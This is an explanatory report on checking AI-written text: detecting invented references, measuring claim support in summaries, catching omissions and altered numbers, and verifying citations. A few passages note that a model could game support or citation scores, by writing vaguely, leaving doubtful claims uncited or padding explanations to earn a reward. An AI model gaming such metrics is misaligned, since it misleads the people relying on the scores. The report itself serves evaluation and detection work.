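More than half of the entries in HALLMARK contain errors. In a real reference list hardly any do, and precision falls as errors become rarer. With D for the detection rate, F for the false-positive rate and x for the prevalence, as before, Bayes' rule gives

precision = D·x / (D·x + F·(1 − x)).

Among 10,000 references, 2% of them invented, Opus 4.7 would catch 181 of the 200 invented ones (90.6%) and wrongly flag 1,509 of the 9,800 real ones (15.4%). About one in nine of its 1,690 flags (10.7%) would be correct. The two-stage system would catch 198 invented references and wrongly flag 363 real ones, so about one in three of its flags would be correct.

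Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for a conference. It is close to the estimate for SSRN, but about five times the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv. The difference is partly one of definition, because HALLMARK also counts real works with wrong details. If the invented share really is 0.39%, precision is much lower:

| Checker | Correct flags at 2% | Correct flags at 0.39% |
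|---|---|---|
| Identifier lookup alone | 1 in 11 | 1 in 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 1 in 9 | 1 in 44 |
| GPT-5.1 with database tools | 1 in 25 | 1 in 127 |
| Fixed rules, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 11 |

The checkers rank in the same order in both columns because the order depends only on the ratio of D to F. Identifier lookup and Opus 4.7 have similar ratios (5.1 and 5.9), so their precision is similar, even though Opus finds four times as many errors.

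For an author, the number of flags per paper may matter more. If a paper has 40 references, all real, and the two-stage system's errors fall at random, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one is 1 − 0.963⁴⁰, or 78%. A conference that rejected papers based on a flag alone would reject most honest authors, even with the best system in the table.

### CiteCheck, CiteAudit and a test of five tools

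Three other tests differ in what they count as an error, so their figures aren't directly comparable with HALLMARK's. For *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) started with 982 real physics references. They left 356 unchanged, altered details such as the year or an author's name in 300, and had a language model turn the other 326 into references to papers that don't exist. Their checker searches several databases for the closest real work, and a model then scores the match from 0 to 10. References that score at least 7.25 count as exact, those below 1.25 as "major" hallucinations, and those in between as "minor" ones. Khajavi and colleagues chose these thresholds using 190 of the references and tested the system on the other 792.

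CiteCheck put 88.9% of the references in the right group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70.1% right from memory, 81.6% with web search, and 83.2% with web search and worked examples. Search helped here, unlike in HALLMARK. One likely reason is that 85% of these references lead to arXiv, so a search would miss few real works. CiteCheck was nearly perfect on the invented papers, and most of its errors came from mixing up exact references and real ones with small mistakes.

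*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger collection of 6,475 correct and 2,967 "fake" citations. It counts a citation as fake if the title, authors, identifier, venue or year doesn't match the record, with some allowance for name formats and for preprints later published in a journal. Its own checker divides the work among five programs, which extract the citation's fields, look for earlier verdicts, search the web, search scholarly databases and decide whether the citation is fake.

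Shi and colleagues also ran GPTZero's tool on the fakes. It caught 1,809 of the 2,500 they had generated and 338 of the 467 they had collected from real papers, or 72% of each set. They conclude from the equal rates that their generated errors resemble natural ones, but the tool could have missed quite different errors in the two sets. GPTZero says the same tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. That figure may be higher partly because the company doesn't count mistakes that a person could plausibly have made, such as an obvious misspelling, as flaws.

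Badalova and Mayr, at the German social-science institute GESIS, tested five freely available tools on three documents with 104 references. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
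| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the good references. HalRef flagged 75% of the good references and 73% of the problem ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in these documents. Its designers intended it for papers in the layout of one group of conferences, which may partly explain this result. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document.

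These false-positive rates, from 28% to 75%, are far above the 3.7% of HALLMARK's two-stage system. The difference in input probably matters a great deal. HALLMARK supplies each reference divided into labelled fields, while these tools often had to extract the references from a PDF, the step that misled İlter. A low error rate on clean entries is therefore weak evidence of how a checker will perform on uploaded papers.

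### What ICLR and ACL did with flagged papers

ICLR, another large AI conference, screened submissions for its 2026 meeting with a system that extracted the references and searched for them in several databases and on the web. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, by the organisers, reports that the system had a "significant false positive rate". For instance, it flagged references to papers in other languages when authors had translated the titles into English. Senior reviewers called area chairs therefore looked at the flags first, and the conference's chairs then checked every flagged reference. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. ICLR rejected all papers with confirmed invented references without further review, but let authors appeal. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions this way for all kinds of violations, and the retrospective doesn't give the number with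 invented references.

ACL, the main conference on language processing, acted much later in the process. Its chairs ran an automated check on the final versions of papers they had already accepted for 2026. According to the *ACL Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*, experts then reviewed every flagged citation and confirmed references to non-existent works in over 100 papers. ACL withdrew its acceptance of all these papers, although some authors had probably already booked travel. It later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

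Both conferences used software only to choose which references people should check, which makes sense given the precision figures. Human review removes the false alarms but can't catch invented references that the software accepted. It is also hard to scale. If ICLR's submissions had 40 references each, a false-positive rate of 3.7% would produce almost 29,000 false flags.

Other conferences are adopting similar checks. EMNLP, which covers the same field as ACL, will use GPTZero's tool to scan every reference list for its 2026 meeting. According to GPTZero, senior organisers will verify the flags, and researchers whose paper has an unverifiable reference may lose the right to submit to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. The definition of an invented reference matters a great deal when it can lead to such penalties.

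### Is a real work with wrong details an invention?

One of the 100 citations on GPTZero's list refers to a real paper on a reasoning test called MuSR. The entry has the right title but omits two authors, adds a researcher who wasn't involved, and names the wrong conference and year. A reader who searched for the title would find the paper within seconds.

GPTZero counts this as a hallucination because, in its view, language models often make such mistakes and people rarely do. CiteAudit would also call it fake, and CiteCheck would call it a minor hallucination. The *Lancet* letter, as quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, uses "fabricated" only for references whose titles match no existing publication. Zhao and colleagues also look only at titles, so neither audit would count it.

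NeurIPS took a lenient view of GPTZero's findings. Its board said in a statement to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author may have known the right work, given a language model a partial description and asked it to format the reference. This fits one correction on GPTZero's page, for a paper on scientific discovery whose authors explained that an entry had gone wrong when they generated it and named the real paper they had meant to cite. Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, quotes a colleague who thinks hallucinated references are "very much typos".

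ACL's chairs take the opposite view of works that don't exist and hold authors responsible for confirming that every cited work is real, whether a person or a model wrote the entry. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critical reply to the NeurIPS board, raises the question of what readers can infer about the rest of a paper from an invented reference. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Moderators don't systematically check references, but by August 2025 an estimated 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the share in accepted ones. Invented references seem to occur alongside other problems, but an average can't show whether a particular paper is sound.

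The definition also affects which checker looks best. Four of HALLMARK's error types involve real works cited with wrong details. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on these as false accusations, the rule-based program on its own overtook the two-stage system. They now ask conferences to agree on a definition. A checker could avoid part of the dispute by reporting which fields are wrong instead of a single verdict. For the MuSR entry, it would report that the title matches but the authors, conference and year don't. The organisers would then decide what penalty, if any, to apply.

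Spinellis would rather make the errors harder to introduce. He suggests that each paper carry the official record for every DOI it cites, in machine-readable form. A program could then compare each record with the registry without parsing a printed reference or guessing which work it means. Only references without a DOI would still need a search. A model could still print a reference that differs from the embedded record, so he would also compare the two.

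## Summaries and answers: judging a text claim by claim

Once a program has found the right document, a reader still has to compare it with the text. This is easiest for summaries and for answers based on a supplied document, because the checker has the whole source. Models add unsupported material even in these tasks. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that a public summarisation test in October 2026 found hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from four companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI). GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%.

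### The support rate

The standard method has four steps. A model splits the text into claims, finds the passage in the document that bears on each claim, and judges whether the passage supports it. Code then calculates the share of supported claims:

support rate = supported claims / all checkable claims

Suppose the report of an imaginary drug trial says that 200 patients took the drug for eight weeks, that 12 improved and that 30 suffered serious harm. A model summarises it like this:

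> The trial gave 200 patients the drug for eight weeks. Twelve of them improved, most of them women. The results are encouraging.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The trial had 200 patients | Supported |
| They took the drug for eight weeks | Supported |
| Twelve improved | Supported |
| Most of those who improved were women | Not supported |
| The results are encouraging | Opinion, so not checkable |

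The support rate is 3/4, or 75%. The claim about women counts against the summary even though it may be true, because the report doesn't mention it.

The score also depends on how the checker counts. If it treated the opinion as an unsupported claim, the rate would be 3/5, or 60%. If it treated the whole first sentence as one claim, the rate would be 2/3, or 67%. Models do split texts differently. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22.4 claims per article and Gemma-27b 14.0. Khatchadourian adds that developers have to define numerical tolerances and decide how several pieces of evidence can jointly support one claim and what to do with unresolved claims. Two support rates are comparable only if the same checker produced both.

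### From FActScore to trained checkers

The best-known version of this method is FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on biographies. It splits a text into "atomic facts" and calculates the share that an outside source supports. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt and Dennig, 2025) defines an atomic fact as the smallest factual statement that still makes sense by itself.

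*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two successors from 2024. SAFE rewrites vague references, so that "he won it twice" names the person and the prize. It also removes irrelevant claims, but critics found that it removed many claims worth checking too. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims, so it would skip "the results are encouraging". The four methods that *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses still split a text into claims and verify them, but they differ in the size of the claims, the evidence and how they reach a verdict.

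Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can lose part of its meaning. If a checker splits "revenue grew faster than costs" into "revenue grew" and "costs grew", the comparison is lost. *LOOMSUM* (2026), which deals with summaries of text and tables, therefore lets a comparison of several values remain one claim. It also lets a claim span several sentences if a phrase such as "this increase" connects them.

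Other researchers have concentrated on the verdict itself, and train small models to do nothing except judge a claim against a document.

### How FaithLens works

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a model of this kind that also explains its verdicts. It has 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run cheaply. It accepts a claim if an ordinary reader would agree that "according to the document, the claim is true". The training had four stages:

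1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, received documents and claims from public datasets with known answers. For each pair it wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict.
2. Code removed examples with a wrong verdict. It also removed explanations that didn't make the small model more confident of the right verdict, and examples that didn't help it with at least half of a varied set of other cases. Filtering cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.
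3. The small model learned to imitate the remaining examples.
4. It then practised on new claims and earned one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led an untrained model to the correct verdict.

The last reward is a clever way to score explanations without human raters, but an explanation that contained only the correct verdict could also earn the point.

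Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on twelve datasets. Eleven come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. These eleven include news summaries, meeting summaries and long answers to questions. The twelfth, HoVer, contains claims that a reader can check only by combining several facts. The score is macro-F1. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for supported and unsupported claims so that the more common label doesn't dominate.

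| Model | Average macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck, an earlier trained checker | 80.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the model FaithLens started from | 56.3 | – |

The difference in cost is more impressive than the difference in accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored higher than FaithLens on seven of the twelve datasets and tied on one. FaithLens has the higher average mainly because it scored 6.3 points higher on a set of one-sentence news summaries and 7.4 points higher on a set of meeting summaries.

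Splitting the claims further made almost no difference. When GPT-4.1 broke them into atomic facts first, FaithLens rose from 86.4 to 86.6 and GPT-5.2 fell from 86.1 to 85.9. Many claims in these datasets are already single sentences, so there was little left to split.

### The latest results on LLM-AggreFact

The public leaderboard for LLM-AggreFact uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. In mid-November 2026, the model nimble-v4-max had the best published average, 79.45. These scores aren't comparable with those of FaithLens, because Si and colleagues used a different measure and a cleaned version of the data.

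Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, report that it averages 79.51 on all 29,320 test claims. The 95% interval is 78.47 to 80.53, so the two systems are level. GauntletScore breaks each claim into parts and has two fast commercial models judge them. Unless both confidently accept the claim, a slower and more expensive model judges it too. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the models agree on it.

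On average, GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its fast models, used alone, accepts 89.1% and catches 66.6%. Which is more useful depends on how common errors are. In RAGTruth, the largest dataset, only 7.8% of claims are unsupported. GauntletScore caught 90.8% of those but also rejected 15.1% of supported claims, so only about a third of the claims it flagged were actually unsupported. The fast model caught fewer errors, but nearly half of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

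Splitting did seem to help with longer summaries. On a set of news articles with summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries and the fast model caught 21. GauntletScore got 15 summaries right that the fast model got wrong, and in eight of these the reason was that it read the summary one sentence at a time. (AI agents did this analysis, and nobody checked it by hand.)

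Another benchmark, Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, ranks the models that write the answers. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes its 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three model judges check whether a response is eligible, then whether the document supports it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an early leader with 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) presents a second version with the same requests but different judges. The people who wrote the requests were told to avoid mathematical reasoning, so a high score is weak evidence that a model's calculated figures are correct.

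### What the human labels measure

All the checkers' scores on LLM-AggreFact depend on human labels, some of which are wrong. Si and colleagues used the cleaned data because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. They also note that people who label such data often disagree.

Some disagreement comes from how researchers turn ratings into labels. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, by Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), people rated answers from 1 to 5, and answers rated 3 or higher counted as faithful. Raters could abstain, and the study excluded those answers, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

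In most benchmarks, a summary is supposed to count as faithful only if every sentence is. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that people who give one label to a whole summary don't apply this rule. They had five models judge every sentence in four benchmarks. For each summary, they calculated the lowest sentence score, which follows the strict rule, and the average. If two of three sentences are faithful, the lowest score is 0 and the average is 0.67.

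In two of the benchmarks, the human labels followed the average score more closely than the lowest score for all five models that judged the sentences. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. The team then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful even though all five models had flagged a sentence. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful.

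A strict checker loses points on the benchmark for finding such an error, which gives lenient checkers an advantage. The top-scoring checker on this kind of benchmark may therefore not be the best choice when a single wrong sentence matters.

### Missing facts

If the model that summarised the drug trial deletes the claim about women, the summary's support rate rises from 75% to 100%. The summary still doesn't mention that 30 of the 200 patients suffered serious harm. The formula doesn't account for this omission because it counts only claims in the text.

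Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of AI-written notes on medical consultations, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. To test whether model judges notice omissions, the team made 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered, and paired each with the correct note. They tried eight judge designs, which differed in instructions, answer format and number of votes.

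The judges scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%. Telling the judge to look for missing information helped only slightly. One judge given this instruction, but not the correct note for comparison, flagged 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete ones.

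The remedy that worked best was to check in the opposite direction. A model first lists the facts in the transcript of the consultation and then looks for each of them in the note. This gives it something definite to search for. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
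| One prompt that lists and checks all the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both still miss most omissions. They do especially badly when a note mentions the fact twice and loses only one of the mentions.

A coverage score measures the share of the source's facts that appear in the summary. But a good summary leaves most facts out, so a checker also needs to know which ones matter. When two models graded the importance of the same medical details, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. Kappa was 0.66 in a later test that used a written grading guide, but the models and details were also different.

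*OmitEHR* (2026) learns which sentences in a patient's record are important by studying which ones clinicians included in summaries they wrote before language models were common. It then looks for similar sentences that a model's summary leaves out. Two doctors reviewed its suggestions for 25 hospital admissions. It found an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary that at least one doctor confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a system built from language models. But clinicians leave things out too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes from two public collections and found at least one significant discrepancy with the transcript in every note.

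Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for a missing fact by changing the source. Suppose a transcript says that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. The program changes this to "nearly two thirds" and measures how probable a language model finds the same summary before and after:

drop = log-probability with the original source − log-probability with the changed source

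Both values are averaged per token so that long summaries don't get larger drops just for being long. The summary's probability should drop noticeably if it mentions the three quarters and change little if it omits them.

The team measured success with AUC, the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen bad text as worse than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 80 pairs of summaries, one with a particular fact and one without it, the method reached 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model. The best method that only compared texts reached 0.64. But harmless rewording of the source also changed the probabilities. After the team corrected a simpler version of the method for this, its AUC was only 0.59 to 0.62. The user also has to choose which fact to test.

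### True claims that mislead together

The support rate gives all claims the same weight and ignores their order. A summary of the drug trial could devote four sentences to the 12 patients who improved, mention the 30 harmed patients in a final clause, and still score 100%.

A summary can mislead by changing the order of events, even if every event it reports happened. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the date with John first, the date seems to have provoked the violence.

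They used a model to rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes in this way. FActScore had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating the misleading versions from the accurate ones. GPT-4o mini reached only 0.64 when given the whole summary at once. Their own method, which also checks whether pairs of events are in the right order, beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 points. All these results come from models that are now old, and stronger ones may detect more.

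A model can raise its support rate by leaving out details, which gives it an incentive to be vague. "Some patients improved" is as well supported as "12 of 200 patients improved" and much harder to get wrong. Publishing the number of supported claims next to the rate would make such omissions easier to spot.

A summary can also be more definite than its source. Fox and colleagues found a note in which "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a firm diagnosis. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives its judge a list of ten error types to look for in financial summaries, including lost qualifiers and flipped negations. The list omits emphasis and vague wording.

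### Altered numbers

Code should be better at catching changed numbers than any other kind of error. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested whether models notice them too. The researchers took true claims from fact-checking websites, changed a number in each so that the claim was no longer true, and gave models the altered claim with the original evidence. The table shows how many altered claims each model rejected. Most of the examples come from an earlier study, *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025).

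| Change | Example | GPT-5.4 Pro | Trained Qwen3-8B | What a code comparison needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different value in words | "12" becomes "fifteen" | 86% | 96% | Conversion of words to digits |
| Different rounded value | "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1200 dollars" | 93% | 96% | A tolerance for "about" |
| Wrong range | "25 percent" becomes "between 30 and 40 percent" | 93% | 96% | Both ends of the range |
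| Random value | "100,000" becomes "423,823" | 90% | 99.5% | Only the two numbers |
| Flipped sign | "4%" becomes "-4%" | 39% | 98% | The sign as well as the digits |
| Hidden value | "100,000" becomes a row of # signs | 17% | 100% | A rule that rejects # signs |

GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 74% of the altered claims, or about 87% if we exclude those with hidden numbers. It is debatable whether a claim with a hidden number is false, and "cannot tell" would be a better answer, but the test didn't offer it. Accepting claims with flipped signs is a clearer failure, and code would easily catch these as long as the extractor keeps the minus sign.

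Training made a small model much better at this, including on some kinds of change left out of its training. When Aarnes and Setty left out rounded values, ranges or random values, the model still rejected 94% to 98% of those changes. It did much worse when they left out numbers written as words (rejecting 62%), flipped signs (67%) or hidden numbers (13%). A version they trained only on unaltered claims rejected fewer than 9% of the altered ones, apparently because it had learned to approve any claim that resembled the evidence.

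The training also lowered accuracy from 91% to 78% on a second test, in which the claim stayed the same and the number in the evidence changed. The trained model accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a film having "grossed more than $25 million". It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers were close. Training on both kinds of example raised accuracy to 98% on both tests. Code that compares the numbers gets the film example right without any training, but only if the extractor records "more than" along with the number.

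A cruder program that only checks whether the same numbers appear in both texts can fail in two ways. First, it can reject supported claims. GauntletScore's rule for comparing the numbers in a claim with those in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. A correct claim can contain a number that isn't in the source, for example because the writer rounded a figure or added two together.

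The other error is to accept a claim that has the right numbers in the wrong relation, the problem Khatchadourian raised about account limits. If the source gives a balance of $900 and a limit of $1,000, the claim "the $900 balance exceeded the $1,000 limit" matches the source on every name and number but is false. To catch this, the extractor has to record which figure is the balance, which is the limit, and that the claimed relation is "exceeded". The code can then test whether 900 is greater than 1,000.

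## Whether the cited work supports the sentence

A summary comes with its source, so the checker knows which document to read. A model that answers a medical question or writes a research report usually chooses its own sources, so the checker has to fetch each one first. An unsupported sentence is easy to miss because the cited work is often real and on the right subject. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that said SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for testing language models, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The model cited the SimpleQA paper with the correct details, but according to that paper, the questions should have answers that don't change over time.

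### From the link to the whole work

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It divides the first two into five steps.

| Question | What can settle it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link open? | Code | It may lead to a different work |
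| Is it the work named? | Mostly code | The work may not contain the quoted passage |
| Does the passage occur in it? | Code | The passage may not support the claim |
| Does the passage support the claim? | A human or model reader | The rest of the work may qualify it |
| Does the whole work support the claim? | A reader with the full text | The work may be wrong, out of date or about other patients |

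First, a program requests the page and reads the status code. A code of 404 means the page isn't there, though it may have existed earlier. A code of 403 means the server refuses access, perhaps only to programs. Neither code proves that the model invented the address. A success code doesn't prove that the work is there either, because some sites return one with a page that says "not found".

A good score on one step of citation checking is weak evidence of a good score on another. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that between 3% and 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated, and points out that tests of support assume the page exists. Suppose 10% of a system's citations have fabricated links and 90% of the rest support their claims. A test that skips the fabricated links will report 90%, but only 81% of all the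 citations support their claims. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines had fully correct bibliographic details. It calls this an upper bound on reliability because the study did not check whether the cited works supported the recommendations.

A citation's link can work but lead to the wrong article. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin and colleagues in which three models used web search to write 270 cardiology reviews. The team compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found problems with 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were complete fabrications. In 77% of them, a valid PubMed number led to a different article from the one named.

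These wrong numbers are failures of reference resolution, which code can catch by comparing titles, but Yesil Science presents them as real papers cited for claims they never made. The same study tested a language-model checker on 270 references that experts had judged. The checker found 60 of the 62 problem references and accepted 98.6% of the others, raising about three false alarms. This is an excellent result, but mostly for matching numbers to articles, and it doesn't show that the checker can tell whether an article supports a sentence.

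### Matching quotations and pointing to passages

If a model supports a claim with a quotation, code can search for the quotation in the source. The code first has to put both texts into a common form, because text from a PDF contains line breaks, split words and several kinds of quotation mark. It should then require an exact match. Allowing small differences works fairly well for titles but is dangerous for quotations. "The drug did not reduce mortality in older patients" and the same sentence without "not" are 92% similar by the formula that reference checkers use for titles.

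An exact match can mislead too. A program that searches for "the drug reduces mortality" will find those words in the sentence "We found no evidence that the drug reduces mortality". Requiring the match to cover a whole sentence prevents this particular error.

A safer design doesn't let the model write the quotation at all. The software developer Simon Willison describes a pattern that Matt Yeung named Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies the passage from the source without the model rewriting it. Anthropic offers this to developers who use its Claude models. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for the feature, describes these steps:

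1. The developer supplies the documents and switches citations on.
2. Software splits the documents into sentences, or uses blocks of text that the developer has prepared.
3. Claude writes an answer and marks, in a fixed format, which sentences support each part of it.
4. Software converts the marks into positions in the documents and copies out the text found there.

In the documentation's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The answer "the grass is green" comes with a pointer to the first 20 characters of the document and a quotation of the sentence found there. Proof-Carrying Numbers applies the same idea to numbers.

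One version of the documentation states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A developer guide, also from Anthropic, adds that the feature won't cite any document or location outside the supplied sources. So the cited passage always exists, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether it supports the sentence. If Claude wrote "the grass is blue" and pointed to the same 20 characters, the pointer would still be valid.

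Some claims also get no citation. Anthropic warns that if a developer asks for the answer only as JSON, a common data format, the response may contain few citations or none. If a developer asks for a list of fields, each field isn't guaranteed to have a value or a citation. Claude can't cite images or scanned pages without readable text. It reads the title and background notes that a developer attaches to a document but can't cite them, so a claim taken from those notes will have no citation or a wrong one. A citation normally covers at least a whole sentence, so it can't cut "no evidence that" off the front of a finding, but it can omit a qualification in the next sentence.

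### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually score support with two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are fully supported by their citations taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to. Despite their names, both measure how well the text is cited, not how accurately the checker works.

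Suppose a model writes four statements about an imaginary blood-pressure drug and cites five sources, A to E.

| Statement | Citations | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure | A, B | A reports this; B only counts how many people take the drug |
| One patient in ten develops a cough | C | C mentions the cough but gives no rate |
| Patients with kidney disease need a lower dose and monthly blood tests | D, E | D covers the dose, E the blood tests |
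| Pregnant women should not take it | None | – |

The citations fully support the first and third statements, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. D and E each support only half of their statement, but together they support all of it. For precision, A, D and E help and B doesn't. C is debatable. Under a strict rule, a citation counts only if the statement ends up fully supported, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, has its judge check only whether a passage supports some key points of the statement. By that test C would pass, and precision would be 4/5, or 80%.

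It makes sense to report recall and precision together because each is easy to inflate. A model can raise its recall by attaching ten sources to every sentence, which lowers its precision, or raise its precision by citing sources only for the most obvious claims. Uncited statements therefore have to count against recall, as they do in *DEEPRUBRIC*, or a model can score better by leaving its doubtful claims uncited.

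### SourceCheckup: medical answers

SourceCheckup (Wu et al., 2025) measures something close to recall for medical answers. Seven models answered 800 common medical questions and cited their sources. A language model then split the answers into statements, software downloaded the cited pages, and the same language model judged whether the pages supported each statement. This produced about 58,000 pairs of statement and source. A panel of doctors judged a sample and agreed with the model about 88% of the time.

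Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers contained something that the cited sources didn't fully support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers weren't fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* concludes from this that a working link doesn't ensure a supported answer, even when the model retrieves pages before it writes.

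The two figures for GPT-4o also suggest that the failures cluster. If 30% of statements failed at random, an answer with three statements would be fully supported only 34% of the time (0.7³). More than half the answers were fully supported, so some answers must have been much worse than others. Checking one or two statements in an answer is therefore a better guide to the rest than if failures were random.

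### HalluHard: what web search fixes

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. (The programming questions work differently. The judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist.)

The checker extracts claims that carry a citation and samples five from each answer. For each claim, it searches the web in up to five rounds, opens full pages and PDFs, and keeps the passages most similar to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini then judges whether the cited work exists with the details given (the reference verdict) and whether it fully supports the claim (the content verdict). Partial support counts as a failure. If either verdict is negative, the claim counts as a hallucination.

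These are the results for questions about research papers, as percentages of claims. The middle column is the total minus the wrong references.

| Model | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

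Search removed most of the wrong references for both models but reduced unsupported claims much less. Among claims with a correct reference, search lowered the unsupported share from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude.

Fan and colleagues think the difference comes from what the models cited. Neither model could open the PDFs it found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 tended to cite the papers anyway, while Claude more often cited encyclopaedia-like pages, which it could read. Part of Claude's lead may therefore reflect easier sources rather than greater care. Search also didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal questions, where its rate rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. All these models date from late 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, but the distinction between the two kinds of failure still applies.

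To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers about research.

| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, which reads only search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Checking the full text instead of snippets changed some verdicts. One claim, about how leptoquarks (a type of hypothetical particle) affect a rare decay, cited a long review article. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the article was a general review. HalluHard's judge found the discussion in the full article and accepted the claim, as the students did. Lack of context explained about half of the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong.

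Most of the remaining disagreements were about strictness, with the judge sometimes stricter than a human checker and sometimes more lenient. The judge rejected a claim citing a book on how students learn from struggle, because the model had added sample questions for a physics class that weren't in the book. It accepted a claim about a trademark case over the name "Fish-Fri", though a human checker thought the claim stated a broader rule than the court had. The two students also disagreed with each other about whether a source has to use the claim's own terms. A more capable judge wouldn't settle this, because it depends on what "supports" means.

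In law, a human checker agreed with 86% of the judge's content verdicts on 100 claims. The checker saw each verdict before agreeing or disagreeing with it, which may have raised that figure.

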